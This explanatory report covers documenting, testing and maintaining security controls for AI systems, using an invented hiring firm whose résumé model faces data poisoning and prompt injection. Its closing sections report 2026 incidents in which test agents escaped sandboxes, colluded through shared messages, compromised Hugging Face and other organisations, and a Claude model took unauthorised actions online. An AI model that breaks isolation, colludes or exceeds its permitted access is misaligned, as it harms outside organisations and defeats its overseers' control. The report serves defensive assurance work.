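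The main reply is that a control shouldn't depend on its design staying secret. Employees leave, documents leak, and patient attackers can learn a lot by experimenting. Cryptographers have long designed encryption to remain secure even if the attacker knows everything except the key. Secrecy also protects companies with weak security from criticism and leaves customers and the public to take companies' word that their controls work.

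Whether publishing the details of a control weakens it depends on the control. Thiergart and colleagues publicly describe a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, and a rule that two people must authorise critical operations. An attacker who knows about the limit still can't send data any faster. These measures come from a draft standard, though, so publishing them doesn't reveal how any particular company is set up. Publishing a phrase filter's threshold, by contrast, would let attackers stay below it.

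Developers could therefore publish more than general summaries without helping attackers much. They could describe mechanisms that work even when attackers know about them, state how many people have access to the weights, and report which controls an outside assessor tested and with what result. Developers should keep exact thresholds, network details and unfixed weaknesses private, but assessors need to see them. The hiring firm could tell applicants that it checks résumés for attempts to manipulate the model and that a person reviews any suspicious résumés, without giving exact figures.

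### Drafting descriptions with a language model

Writing hundreds of descriptions is tedious, so organisations have a reason to give the work to a language model. FedRAMP makes this easier by offering its rules in a text format for AI agents (FedRAMP, 2026). But if the model has only the text of a control, it can do little more than write a longer version of the short SI-10 description. It may also make up details, such as a daily review that nobody carries out.

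No published work seems to measure how often language models make such mistakes in control descriptions. The closest evidence concerns other tasks. *Auspex*, for instance, reports that experts generally found an AI tool's threat scenarios clear, but a clear description can still be false.

The hiring firm could measure the errors itself by splitting each draft into separate factual claims and checking them against the code, settings and test reports. Suppose 20 drafts contain 200 claims, and 12 of those are wrong or unsupported. The error rate is only 6 per cent of claims, but if each error is in a different draft, 60 per cent of the drafts contain one. Checking claims also can't reveal what a draft leaves out, so the data science lead should write down the control's known limits before reading the draft, and then check whether it includes them.

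The firm can avoid some errors by not asking the language model for facts that other software can supply. A simple program can copy version numbers, thresholds and test dates exactly from the settings and logs into the description. The model could then explain how the control works, and the data science lead, who owns the control, would have to check and approve the explanation.

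## Checking controls and building the case for assurance

The hiring firm's description of SI-10 is precise enough to test, but so far only the people who built the check have tested it. A customer has more reason to trust the control if someone else has compared the description with the system. NIST calls this comparison a control assessment and publishes procedures for it in SP 800-53A, the companion to its control catalogue. Organisations can use the procedures for self-assessments or independent assessments and can tailor them to their needs (NIST, 2021).

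### Three claims about one control

When the software lead says that SI-10 is "in place", the lead could mean that the firm has documented the check, that the check operates, or that it reduces the risk of poisoned résumés. NIST has long separated similar questions. In 2008, NIST's *Guide for Assessing the Security Controls in Federal Information Systems* called for assessing whether controls were "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". NIST (2022) describes the current edition similarly.

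Suppose the log for the latest hiring round shows that the store held back 60 of 2,000 résumés and that a data scientist reviewed all 60 (these figures, like all the firm's figures below, are invented). The log is good evidence that the check operates, but it doesn't show that any of the 60 was poisoned or that the other 1,940 were clean. A test with planted files shows whether the check can catch them, but not whether it stays in operation. The check might catch every planted file in October and do nothing in November because someone switched it off to meet a deadline.

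### Examine, interview and test

SP 800-53A gives assessors three methods. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of online notes on the NIST text, defines them. Examining means reviewing, inspecting, observing or analysing something. Interviewing means holding discussions with individuals or groups. Testing means running a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

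| Method | Example for SI-10 | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Compare the thresholds in the settings file with the description | Whether documents, settings and records agree | A check that has the right settings but doesn't work |
| Interview | Ask the data scientist what happens when 40 résumés are waiting and the release is due tomorrow | Habits and shortcuts that nobody wrote down | Anything the person doesn't know or won't admit |
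| Test | Plant one phrase in 20 files, then in 21 | What the store does in those conditions | What it does in other conditions |

O'Reilly's *Assessment Method Definitions, Applicable Objects, and Attributes*, which reproduces an older edition of the NIST text, lists mechanisms and activities as well as specifications among the things an assessor can examine. An assessor could therefore examine the storage permissions and find that the training pipeline can read résumés it is not supposed to have access to.

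The methods work best together. If the data scientist says that she reads every held résumé, the assessor can check the log, which might show that she approved 40 of them in three minutes. The log wouldn't explain why, but in an interview she might say that most of the held résumés come from graduates of one training course who all copied the same template, so she now approves them without reading them closely. An attacker could get a résumé approved the same way by copying the template.

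NIST also has assessors decide how closely to look (depth) and how much to look at (coverage). For coverage, the assessor might pick 25 review records at random and find that the data scientist finished every review within the five-day limit. The true share of late reviews is then probably below 12 per cent, by the same 3/n approximation that the firm used for its phrases. For more depth, the assessor could read the 25 résumés and judge whether the data scientist made the right decisions, which would take longer but reveal more about the control.

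If the firm's parser is a language model, its answers vary, so one successful test with hidden instructions in a résumé is weak evidence. The assessor should run the same file many times and record how often the parser follows the instructions.

### SAFE-AI's interview questions

Kressel and colleagues worry that assessors who learned their work on ordinary computer systems will overlook threats specific to AI. SAFE-AI therefore includes interview questions for the controls it lists, sorted by environment, platform, model and data. Each question has an expected answer with blanks for the organisation's details. Assessors can use the questions to plan an assessment and then to interview the system's owners. The rest of the process, including the report and the plan for fixing weaknesses, stays the same.

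Some of the questions fit the hiring firm well. Under SI-3, on malicious code, the assessor asks how the organisation looks for backdoors that enter a model through transfer learning, which includes the fine-tuning the firm does after every round. Under SR-2, the assessor asks how the organisation makes sure that changes to a model someone else maintains don't harm the system. Under SI-4, the assessor asks how the organisation knows that the data it acquired hadn't already been poisoned.

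The expected answers are less helpful. The expected answer to the SI-4 question is only that the system detects such poisoning through certain methods, with a blank for the methods. Almost any organisation could fill in the blank, so this answer has the same fault as the short description of SI-10. A different SI-4 answer, on poisoned models, contains a procedure. The organisation builds a test set with answers that people have checked, compares the model's results with it, works out how serious the differences are, traces their source and alerts the security office.

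For SI-10, the assessor asks how the organisation validates its training data, and the answer should include hashes and other ways to detect changes. The hiring firm could truthfully give that answer, but hashes wouldn't catch its poisoned résumés. The assessor would learn more by asking how the store handles a valid file that contains an unusual phrase, and then asking to see the last such file it held back.

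A few questions are also listed under the wrong control. Under AC-7, which covers failed login attempts, the assessor asks how many sessions a user can have at once and when an inactive user is disconnected, but SP 800-53 covers these under other controls. Assessors should check the questions against the catalogue and ask for evidence when they get the expected answer.

### Attackers who adapt

The firm's own test, in which the check held back 30 of 40 fake résumés, used files that the data science lead had prepared in advance. A real attacker can learn how a defence works and change approach until something gets through. Adaptive tests allow for this, and published defences have done badly in them.

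*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks, tailored to each defence, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The original measurements may be accurate, but only for attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

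These results concern language models, so they don't give the hiring firm a miss rate for its phrase check, but they do affect how it should interpret any miss rate. A test report should record what the attackers knew, how many attempts they had, how long they worked and whether any came from outside the team that built the defence. A 75 per cent catch rate is much weaker evidence if the testers weren't allowed to see the thresholds.

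An adaptive test can also overestimate the risk to a particular system. Applicants to the hiring firm never see their scores, and they can't submit thousands of versions of a résumé without someone noticing. Researchers usually give their attackers much better conditions. The filter is still worth having, like the imperfect data screening in Thiergart and colleagues' draft, but the firm shouldn't rest its whole argument on it.

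### What a certificate attests

Customers rarely get to test a supplier's controls, so they often ask for a certificate instead. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside body audited an organisation's AI management system and found that it meets the standard, within the scope stated on the certificate. IEC (2025) classes this as a third-party conformity assessment, available to organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems.

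The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not the models themselves. If the hiring firm had one, a customer could infer that the firm assesses its risks, assigns responsibility for them and audits itself, but not that the scoring model is secure or that SI-10 catches any particular share of poisoned résumés. The firm could earn the certificate with SI-10 only partly in place, as long as it had recorded the gap and was dealing with it properly.

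A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 as an addition to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links the need for specific staff competence criteria to how new the market is. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), an article from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI poses unusual problems for auditors.

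Competence matters because an auditor has to judge whether the organisation's reasons make sense. An auditor who knew only office IT might decide that checking whether each résumé opens is enough to ensure data quality. One who understood how the firm retrains its model would ask what happens to a résumé that opens but contains a planted phrase. A customer should therefore find out whether the certification body works to ISO/IEC 42006, read the certificate's scope and ask for the statement of applicability.

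The questionnaire answers that suppliers publish through STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's programme, address individual controls more directly. But these answers are the supplier's own claims, so a customer should check whether an outside audit also supports the entry.

SB 315 introduces an audit requirement in Illinois from 2028. The value of such a requirement depends on the standard the auditor must use. California requires developers to write their own frameworks. An audit against a framework of that kind could show that a developer had broken its commitments, but would do little to show whether those commitments were too weak.

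### From a list of ingredients to automated scans

Suppliers could also provide evidence about the model itself, starting with an AI bill of materials. This inventory extends the software bill of materials, which lists the libraries and other components in a program. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilots at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that started with such a list and moved away from it.

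In the first pilot, they designed a form with ten categories, including training, testing, deployment and limits on use. Filling it in by hand took too much work to be practical for many models, and many entries relied on statements from the model's publisher that nobody could verify. In the second, they tried the form on the laboratory's internal language-model platform and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. They concluded that a list of a system's contents doesn't show how they might combine to create a vulnerability.

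They also learned that each question should address a particular threat and come with the reason for asking it, a description of a good answer and the reviewer's next step. Developers and deployers need separate forms, since a company that only runs a model can't answer questions about how it was trained. "Undisclosed by publisher" should be an acceptable answer, because an honest gap is more useful than a vague yes. The hiring firm could use all of this in its supplier questionnaire.

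The third pilot produced AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), in which software checks a model and records the results. AIRS has 41 fields in five categories, which cover the model's identity, safe packaging, structure, behaviour when it runs and published evaluations. Nathanson and colleagues tried it on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model. They allowed only file formats that can't run code when loaded, and compared the hash of each part of the model with the expected value. They then tested these rules with an unsafe file and a model part with one byte altered. The scanner blocked both and kept signed records of the results.

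Other AIRS checks run the model and measure the probability it assigns to certain texts, which can reveal signs of contaminated or poisoned training data. One measure is the share of contaminated items a check catches when it wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Nathanson and colleagues treat the results as reasons to investigate further, not as certification of the model. They also avoid a single overall risk score, which they consider too coarse.

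Automated records of this kind are better than a form because a reviewer can repeat the scan instead of trusting whoever filled in the answers. But the demonstration involved only one model, and blocking one unsafe file and one altered part shows that two rules work, not that the scanner would catch most tampering. Differences between formats are also an obstacle to sharing the results. When the researchers compared the AIRS fields with two standard formats for software bills of materials, SPDX 3.0 matched well on identity and evaluations, but CycloneDX 1.6 had little in common with them.

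AIRS currently covers only language models and only threats that a scan of the model can detect. The hiring firm could use it on the parser, if that is a language model, but not on the scoring model. The firm could use a matching hash to confirm that it received the file the supplier released, but not that the supplier trained the model on clean data.

### Scoring controls by fixed rules

AIRS checks the model, while another research system scores the controls around it. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, wanted different assessors to reach the same result from the same evidence. Their method has three steps:

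1. An assessor reads specified files and scores each control from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). If the files don't exist, the score is 0.
2. Software combines the scores into a strength for each mitigation that MITRE ATLAS lists.
3. Software uses those strengths to rate how feasible each ATLAS attack technique still is, again from 0 to 3.

In the second step, some controls are mandatory and others can substitute for each other. The strength of a mitigation is the lower of two numbers, the weakest mandatory score and the best score among the substitutes:

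strength = min(weakest mandatory score, best substitute score)

Suppose the hiring firm treats its input check (score 2) and provenance records (score 1) as mandatory, and its test before release (3) and ability to restore an old model (2) as substitutes. The mitigation's strength is min(1, 3) = 1. If this mitigation is one of the core defences against poisoning, the software will rate poisoning at 2 or higher. Improving the input check from 2 to 3 won't change the rating, because the provenance records are still the weakest part. The rule is useful because it directs the firm's effort to the control that limits the mitigation's strength.

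Huang and colleagues also used a mathematical solver to check that every possible set of scores produces an answer and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier. The solver found no counterexample in 302 checks. This proves that the rules are consistent, but a rule that linked the wrong control to an attack could still pass every check.

They then applied the method to five open-source AI projects. Only 15 of their 62 controls leave traces in a public code repository, but those 15 were enough to rate 54 attack techniques. To estimate the effect of better security, they hypothetically raised up to eight of the controls to the top score and ran the software again.

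| Project | Techniques rated most feasible, before | After | Summary index, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 19 | 19 | 198 | 184 |
| vLLM | 25 | 25 | 232 | 210 |
| Ultralytics | 42 | 38 | 298 | 256 |
| TorchServe | 30 | 25 | 268 | 230 |
| Cassava example | 54 | 43 | 324 | 266 |

The summary index, which adds up the ratings, improved in all five projects. But in KServe and vLLM the number of techniques in the worst category didn't change, because the core defences against them were still missing. A manager who saw only the index would think the risk had fallen, even though an attacker could still choose from the same 19 or 25 techniques. Huang and colleagues sensibly treat the index as secondary.

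They also made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automated bill of materials and a code scan. In each project, one of 54 techniques moved to the lowest category.

The calculation is deterministic, but people assign the scores it uses. When a second assessor scored KServe and vLLM separately, the two assessors agreed exactly on 18 of 30 scores, and on only seven of 15 for KServe. All but one of the other scores were within one level. Some disagreements arose because one assessor had in effect scored the documentation and the other the operation of the control. In these cases, a document described a practice, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but no file showed that the project enforced it.

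The rules also contain judgements. When the researchers made every control mandatory, all five projects got the worst possible result and the eight improvements made no difference. Because a missing file counts as a missing control, the method can make a project look worse than it is. The cassava project, an example deployment of a leaf classifier, scored zero on everything, perhaps partly because people write few documents for an example. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that organisations keep much of the relevant evidence outside public repositories.

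### Who chooses the tests

Even with good tests, the result also depends on who selects them. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up, by August 2027, at least one regulatory sandbox where companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software for the technical part of this work. A user describes the system and picks tests and controls from a catalogue. The software puts the results of different tools into one format and produces separate views and reports for engineers, lawyers and regulators. The researchers had integrated ten tools when they wrote the paper.

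The researchers tried part of the software in a pilot with an Italian start-up, whose assistant helps people write data protection assessments in three languages. A public benchmark of attacks on language models revealed a weakness, the start-up added safeguards, and a second run showed an improvement. The resulting report became an appendix to the official one. The researchers don't give success rates for either run. Both runs used the same benchmark, so it isn't clear whether the safeguards would help against other attacks. The researchers also ran the tests outside the new software and imported the results, so they claim only that the parts they used, for combining and reporting results, are feasible.

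Buscemi and colleagues point out a conflict of interest that applies to almost any assessment. If the provider influences which tests to run, it can make its system look good by omission, without misreporting anything. For example, the hiring firm could test SI-10 only on text files and leave out the scanned pages.

Buscemi and colleagues propose recording the selection of tests in the log and reproducing it in the report, so that the authority can see what the provider didn't test. The authority can also insist on a minimum set of tests. They say this reduces the conflict without resolving it. The software generated no audit logs during the pilot, so the pilot didn't test the log. A list of completed tests also helps only readers who know which other tests were possible. The hiring firm should list the tests it considered and rejected, with reasons, much as it justifies the controls it leaves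 out. A reader who sees "scanned pages" on that list will know to ask about them.

### An assurance case for the résumé model

By now the firm has test results, logs, interview notes and perhaps a certificate. It still needs an assurance case, which states a claim and explains why the evidence supports it. The firm's main claim could be that it has reduced the risk of poisoned résumés to within its limit. Four smaller claims support it.

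| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every résumé goes through the check before training | Data-flow diagram; storage permissions; planted files sent by every route | The store doesn't check scanned pages |
| 2. The filter and reviewers stop most poisoned résumés | Tests with planted files; review log | Ordinary phrases may fool both |
| 3. A poisoned model would probably fail the test before release | Results for paired résumés, kept for each version | The test covers only phrases that someone thought to try |
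| 4. The firm can quickly undo a poisoned release | A timed exercise in restoring an older model; provenance records | Sources are missing for older records |

The column of weak points is the most useful part because it shows that the first claim is currently false. Scanned résumés reach the training set without a phrase check. The firm has to keep them out until the store can read them, or change the claim, because more evidence about text files wouldn't fix the problem. But keeping scans out would mean the model learns less from the kind of people who send them.

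A critic can also question whether the four claims are enough to support the main one. All four could be true while an employee falsifies hiring results, because the planned check on those results doesn't exist yet. The firm should say that its case covers only poisoned résumés and treat falsified results as a separate risk with its own case. It should also ask someone who didn't write the case to look for gaps like this, preferably someone who gains nothing from an on-time release.

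### Combining two miss rates

The second claim needs a number. Suppose the store can now read scanned pages, and a new test finds that the filter misses 10 per cent of poisoned files. In a separate test, reviewers miss 20 per cent. If both look at every file and either can block it, a poisoned file gets through only when both miss it:

share missed by both = share the filter misses × share of those that the reviewers also miss

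If the failures are independent, the reviewers are as likely to catch a file that the filter missed as any other file. The two controls together then miss 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 per cent. If the reviewers miss every file that the filter misses, the two together miss 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, or 10 per cent, and the reviewers add nothing. The combined miss rate can't exceed 10 per cent, because the filter stops the other 90 per cent by itself.

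It is hard to justify assuming that the filter and the reviewers fail independently. A poisoned résumé that uses ordinary phrases will get past both because the phrases are common. The firm can measure the combined miss rate by giving the reviewers the files that the filter missed. If the filter misses 100 of 1,000 planted files and the reviewers then miss 60 of those 100, the combined miss rate is 6 per cent. Until the firm has run this test, it should state the rate in its assurance case as "up to 10 per cent".

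The calculation also assumes that reviewers see every file, but at the hiring firm they see only the files the filter holds back, which they can release. The filter misses 10 per cent of the poisoned files, and the reviewers wrongly release 20 per cent of the remaining 90 per cent, which is another 18 per cent of all poisoned files. As a result, 28 per cent reach the training set. The reviewers are there to rescue genuine résumés that the filter held back by mistake, and they can't catch the poisoned files it missed because they never see them.

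To get the lower figure, the firm would need people to read all 2,000 résumés in a round, which would take about 167 hours at five minutes each. Recruiters already read the full résumé of anyone they intend to interview, so it would take less time to have them flag odd or repeated wording as they go. This would miss some applicants but include everyone the firm goes on to hire, whose résumés become the model's examples of successful applicants.

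Even a correct miss rate can mislead. The store usually catches either all the files with a given phrase or none of them, so a miss rate of 10 per cent may mean that one attack in ten gets through complete. That would do far more damage than a few stray files from each attack. The firm should report how many separate attacks the check missed as well as how many files.

### Making the case before training

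The hiring firm can build most of its case from tests on a finished model. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed preparing safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that something is safe enough to go ahead with.

The argument is harder to make before training, because there is no model to test yet. The evidence has to come from controls on the training environment, results from earlier models and predictions of what the new model will be able to do. Those predictions can be wrong, so a good case should state which results during training would show that an assumption had failed, and who would then stop the run.

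The hiring firm could do the same on a much smaller scale. Before each retraining, the data science lead could confirm that every résumé has been through the check and record the firm's limit for the paired test. The head of recruitment could then hold to that limit even if the new model is late and its result is only slightly over.

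## Keeping the record accurate as the system changes

The hiring firm retrains its model after every hiring round, so its security plan describes a system that keeps changing. Suppose every line of the SI-10 entry was correct in October 2026. By the following autumn the firm might have a new model, a newer parser and twice as many applicants, and part of the entry would probably be wrong even if nobody had made a mistake. (The firm's figures below are invented.)

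### How a correct description becomes false

Some changes are easy to see. Retraining produces a model that nobody has tested, so results for model 14 don't carry over to model 15. A supplier's update might make the parser tidy up wording it used to copy exactly. If a job board starts sending applications straight to the applicant database, those résumés skip the portal and its file checks. If the parser gets permission to look up employers online, the statement that it can't use the network is no longer true. If someone raises the phrase threshold from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 because a release is late, attackers can plant a phrase in 40 of 2,000 résumés instead of 20.

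A description can also become false while the software and settings stay the same. The threshold is a share of the résumés in a round, so when 5,000 people apply, a phrase can appear in 50 résumés before the store holds any back. An assessor who planted 21 files and still expected the store to hold them would see it let them all through.

The phrase check gets weaker with use because it ignores any phrase that appeared in at least 1 in 1,000 earlier résumés. Suppose the firm has 10,000 earlier résumés, and 15 of this round's 2,000 applicants use an odd phrase. That is too few to trigger the check, so the 15 résumés join the archive. The phrase now appears in 15 of 12,000 earlier résumés, or 1.25 per 1,000, and the check will ignore it in the next round even if 500 applicants use it. The firm could instead compare each round with a fixed set of reviewed résumés, but it would have to update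 that set as ordinary vocabulary changed.

A description can also become less reliable when a more capable model is introduced. The firm may have tested the parser's restrictions with a language model that never found a way around them. If a stronger model replaces it, the permissions stay the same, but the old test is much weaker evidence that the restrictions will hold.

### From a proposed change to a new signature

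CM-4, on impact analyses, requires an organisation to work out how a change will affect security and privacy before making it. For predictive AI, NIST extends this to the model's behaviour. Suppose the software lead proposes parser 3.3, which can read scanned pages. In the proposal, the lead explains what will change, why, and how to go back to version 3.2.

The data science lead then follows the data-flow diagram from the parser and lists each control whose description depends on the parser. SI-10 counts phrases in the parser's output. The test before release, CM-3(2), uses résumés that have been through the parser. The new version includes a text-recognition library, so RA-5 needs another scan and CM-2 needs a new entry. AC-6 needs another review if the parser needs more permissions. The control covering guards at the cloud company's data centre doesn't depend on the parser, so nobody has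 to check it again.

Next, the firm retests the affected controls on a copy of the system. The data science lead plants the same phrase in 21 files, ten text and 11 scanned. The parser misreads the phrase in one scan, so the store counts only 20 and all 21 files get through. A test with only text files would have passed. The software lead changes the store to count near-identical spellings together, and the test passes on the second attempt.

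The firm now revises the description to include the new parser version, separate error rates for text and scans, and a known limit for very poor scans. It keeps the old description with its dates, so anyone investigating a decision made in March can see which checks were running at the time.

Finally, the head of recruitment signs again to accept the remaining risk, because the earlier signature applied to a system that didn't check scans. The firm doesn't need this signature for every small change. It could let the data science lead approve a change if every test passes and the known limits stay the same.

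Routine retraining is easier to manage if the firm sets the conditions for it in advance, as DoD advises. For example, the firm could retrain only when a round has closed, at least 300 hiring results are available and no held résumés are waiting for review. This retraining would go through the usual tests, and any exception would need its own impact analysis. DoD also treats deciding when a model stops learning as an operational risk decision. If SI-10 stopped working, the firm could keep using the current model for another round rather than train on unchecked résumés.

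### Monitoring between changes

This process starts when someone proposes a change, so it misses changes that nobody proposes, such as a larger applicant pool or a supplier's unannounced update. CA-7, on continuous monitoring, helps with these by requiring an organisation to decide what to measure and how often, and to act on the results. "Continuous" here means often enough to support risk decisions, so a weekly or quarterly check can qualify.

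The hiring firm could monitor the size of each round, the share of résumés the store holds back and the time the reviewer spends on each one. Each measure needs a limit and a response for when it is crossed. The store normally holds back about 3 per cent of résumés, so the firm might delay retraining and investigate if that share fell below 1 per cent or rose above 6 per cent.

DoD wants monitoring to detect departures from a model's trained behaviour and floods of junk data meant to influence its outputs. It also warns about inputs that make monitoring take more work. For example, attackers could plant harmless odd phrases in hundreds of résumés so that the reviewer had 600 to read instead of 60. The review would then take 50 hours instead of five, and the reviewer could easily miss a résumé that matters.

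For DoD's own systems, security teams must review controls at least once a year, and adding a new model should trigger vulnerability and code scans. DoD hasn't settled how often to monitor a model's performance or what level is acceptable, and it expects its AI office and the system owners to decide.

### Reconsidering the impact level

DoD recommends that system owners and security teams also review what a system produces to determine whether it now handles other types of information and whether it belongs at a different impact level. They should do this at least at every re-authorization. The authorizing official decides whether to change the level.

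Outputs matter because they can be more sensitive than any single input. Suppose recruiters ask for a summary of each applicant's career gaps, and the parser starts adding guesses about illness or pregnancy. The firm now holds health information that the applicants never gave it. If the firm decides that a leak would do high rather than moderate harm, it has to start from NIST's high baseline and reconsider every control it removed or adjusted, which is far more work than refusing the recruiters' request. It would also have to use NIST's draft guidance for predictive AI with more care, because that guidance assumes a moderate-impact system.

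A private firm has no re-authorization to prompt this review, so the hiring firm could do it once a year and whenever someone asks for a new output or wants to use the scores for another purpose.

### Triggers for the hiring firm

CM-4 applies to every row of the following table, so the table lists only the other controls that the firm should reopen.

| Trigger | Controls to reopen | First thing to check |
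|---|---|---|
| Retraining after a hiring round | CM-2, CM-3(2), RA-5, SR-4 | Do the paired résumés still get the same scores? |
| New parser version | SI-10, CM-2, CM-3(2), AC-6, RA-5 | Does a planted phrase survive in the parser's output? |
| Supplier changes the original model or reports a flaw | SR-4, CM-3(2), SI-10 | Which of the firm's versions came from that release? |
| New source of applications | SI-10, SR-4, CA-3, SC-7 | Does every résumé still pass through the store? |
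| New tool or permission for the parser | AC-6, SC-7, AU-2, SI-4 | Can hidden instructions in a résumé make use of it? |
| Changed threshold, or a much larger round | SI-10 | How many planted files now get through? |
| More capable model in any component | AC-6, SC-7, SI-4 | Do the restrictions hold against the new model? |
| New output or new use of the scores | Impact level, then the whole baseline | Who could suffer harm that the firm hasn't considered? |
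| Screening for other companies | A.10.4 in the statement of applicability | What does each side have to do? |

The technical leads won't be the first to hear about all of these. For instance, the head of recruitment would sign the contract with a job board, so the firm should put the table in its purchasing procedure as well as its security plan.

### Isolation failures in 2026

In July 2026, two AI developers found that their test environments were not isolated as they had believed. OpenAI was measuring how well its models, working as agents, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, separate computing environments meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents still reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised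 parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that isolation between the agents had failed too. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

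OpenAI had some warning. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff opened an incident and began fixing known weaknesses, but the people leading the response didn't know how significant the communication was. OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

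That disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had believed the test machines had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that provided the environment.

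| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard believed to be in place | Sandboxes that separated agents from the internet and from each other | Test machines without internet access |
| What the company found | Agents communicated, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face | An open internet connection and intrusions at three organisations |
| How it found out | A security alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face a day later | A review that began on 23 July; the earliest incidents were in April |
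| Controls changed | Stricter limits on outbound connections, two independent layers of network isolation, wider monitoring and clearer rules on who can stop a run | More monitoring of test records, better investigation tools and stricter checks on vendors |

OpenAI also tied a control to what its models can do. Software must now monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during tests, and during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), if the model can use tools. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

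Anthropic announced further changes on 31 August. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, these included new rules for outside testers and the temporary transfer of 150 product engineers to security work.

Outsiders can't yet tell how well the changes work. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's fixes, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's own report before publication. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors for this retrospective review using what it learned from the incident, so they might do worse against unfamiliar behaviour.

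### What records could have caught

Better records could have exposed places where companies needed to apply safeguards they already had. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in the tests that led to the incident. A table listing each type of work and the monitors that cover it would have had an empty cell for those tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons similarly didn't cover contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

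A component list could also have prompted someone to question OpenAI's isolation of its agents. The agents all installed software packages through one service, which METR understands wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Anyone who had to show that the agents couldn't communicate would have had to explain why they couldn't do so through that service. If someone had linked the May observation to the isolation claim, the claim's status could have changed from "in place" to "unconfirmed" before July.

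A documented safeguard may not actually be in place. Anthropic's instructions for every affected run told the model that it had no internet access when it did, and a contract or plan could have repeated the same mistake. Catching it required someone to try connecting to an outside address from each test machine. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

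Nobody knew about the flaws that OpenAI's agents used, so no record could have listed them. Only testing could have found them, and the sandbox had already passed its tests. A control's description should therefore include the date of the last test and how capable the attacker in that test was, so that a reader can see when the result is out of date. OpenAI writes in its technical report, "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once," and it now plans to have its own models attack its research environments regularly.

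Another incident shows why accurate network records aren't enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the network records could have been accurate; the problem was the model's behaviour. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured test task that has no solution within the rules.

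### How often to reassess

Frequent reassessment takes staff time, but periodic review leaves broken controls unnoticed for longer. If a control is equally likely to break at any time and each check would catch the fault, the fault goes unnoticed for an average of half the interval between checks. The following figures assume four evenly spaced hiring rounds a year, 80 hours for a full review, six hours for tests of the affected controls and half an hour a week for reading alerts.

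| Schedule | Hours a year | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full review once a year | 80 | 26 weeks |
| Full review every round | 320 | 6.5 weeks |
| Yearly review, plus affected controls every round | 104 | 6.5 weeks for those controls, 26 for the rest |
| The same, plus automatic nightly tests | 130 | Half a day for whatever the nightly tests cover |

The last schedule takes less than half as much work as a full review every round and finds some faults much sooner. But the calculation leaves out the work of building the nightly tests and assumes that people read the alerts. If most alerts are false, staff will start to dismiss them, and managers who have to sign every week may stop reading what they sign.

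No published study seems to compare frequent and periodic reassessment for AI systems. The 2026 incidents show how disruptive late discovery can be. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some for several. OpenAI also describes significant costs and delays to its research. But these disruptions came from responding to a failure, so they don't show that weekly reviews would have been worth the money. Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught them.

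Periodic reviews are still necessary because, as OpenAI warns, unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a gap by accident. At the hiring firm, a new job board, a larger round and a slightly higher threshold might each pass an impact analysis but together let far more planted résumés through. Once a year, someone should therefore set aside the list of changes and compare the whole description with the running system.

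The hiring firm can base how often it checks each control on how quickly the control could fail and how much damage a failure could do before the next check. Testing that the parser can't reach the internet takes seconds, so that test can run every night. The phrase check matters most just before training, so the firm should test it before every training round. The boundary diagram and the list of owners can wait for the yearly review, provided the firm also updates the diagram when a connection is added and the list when an owner resigns.
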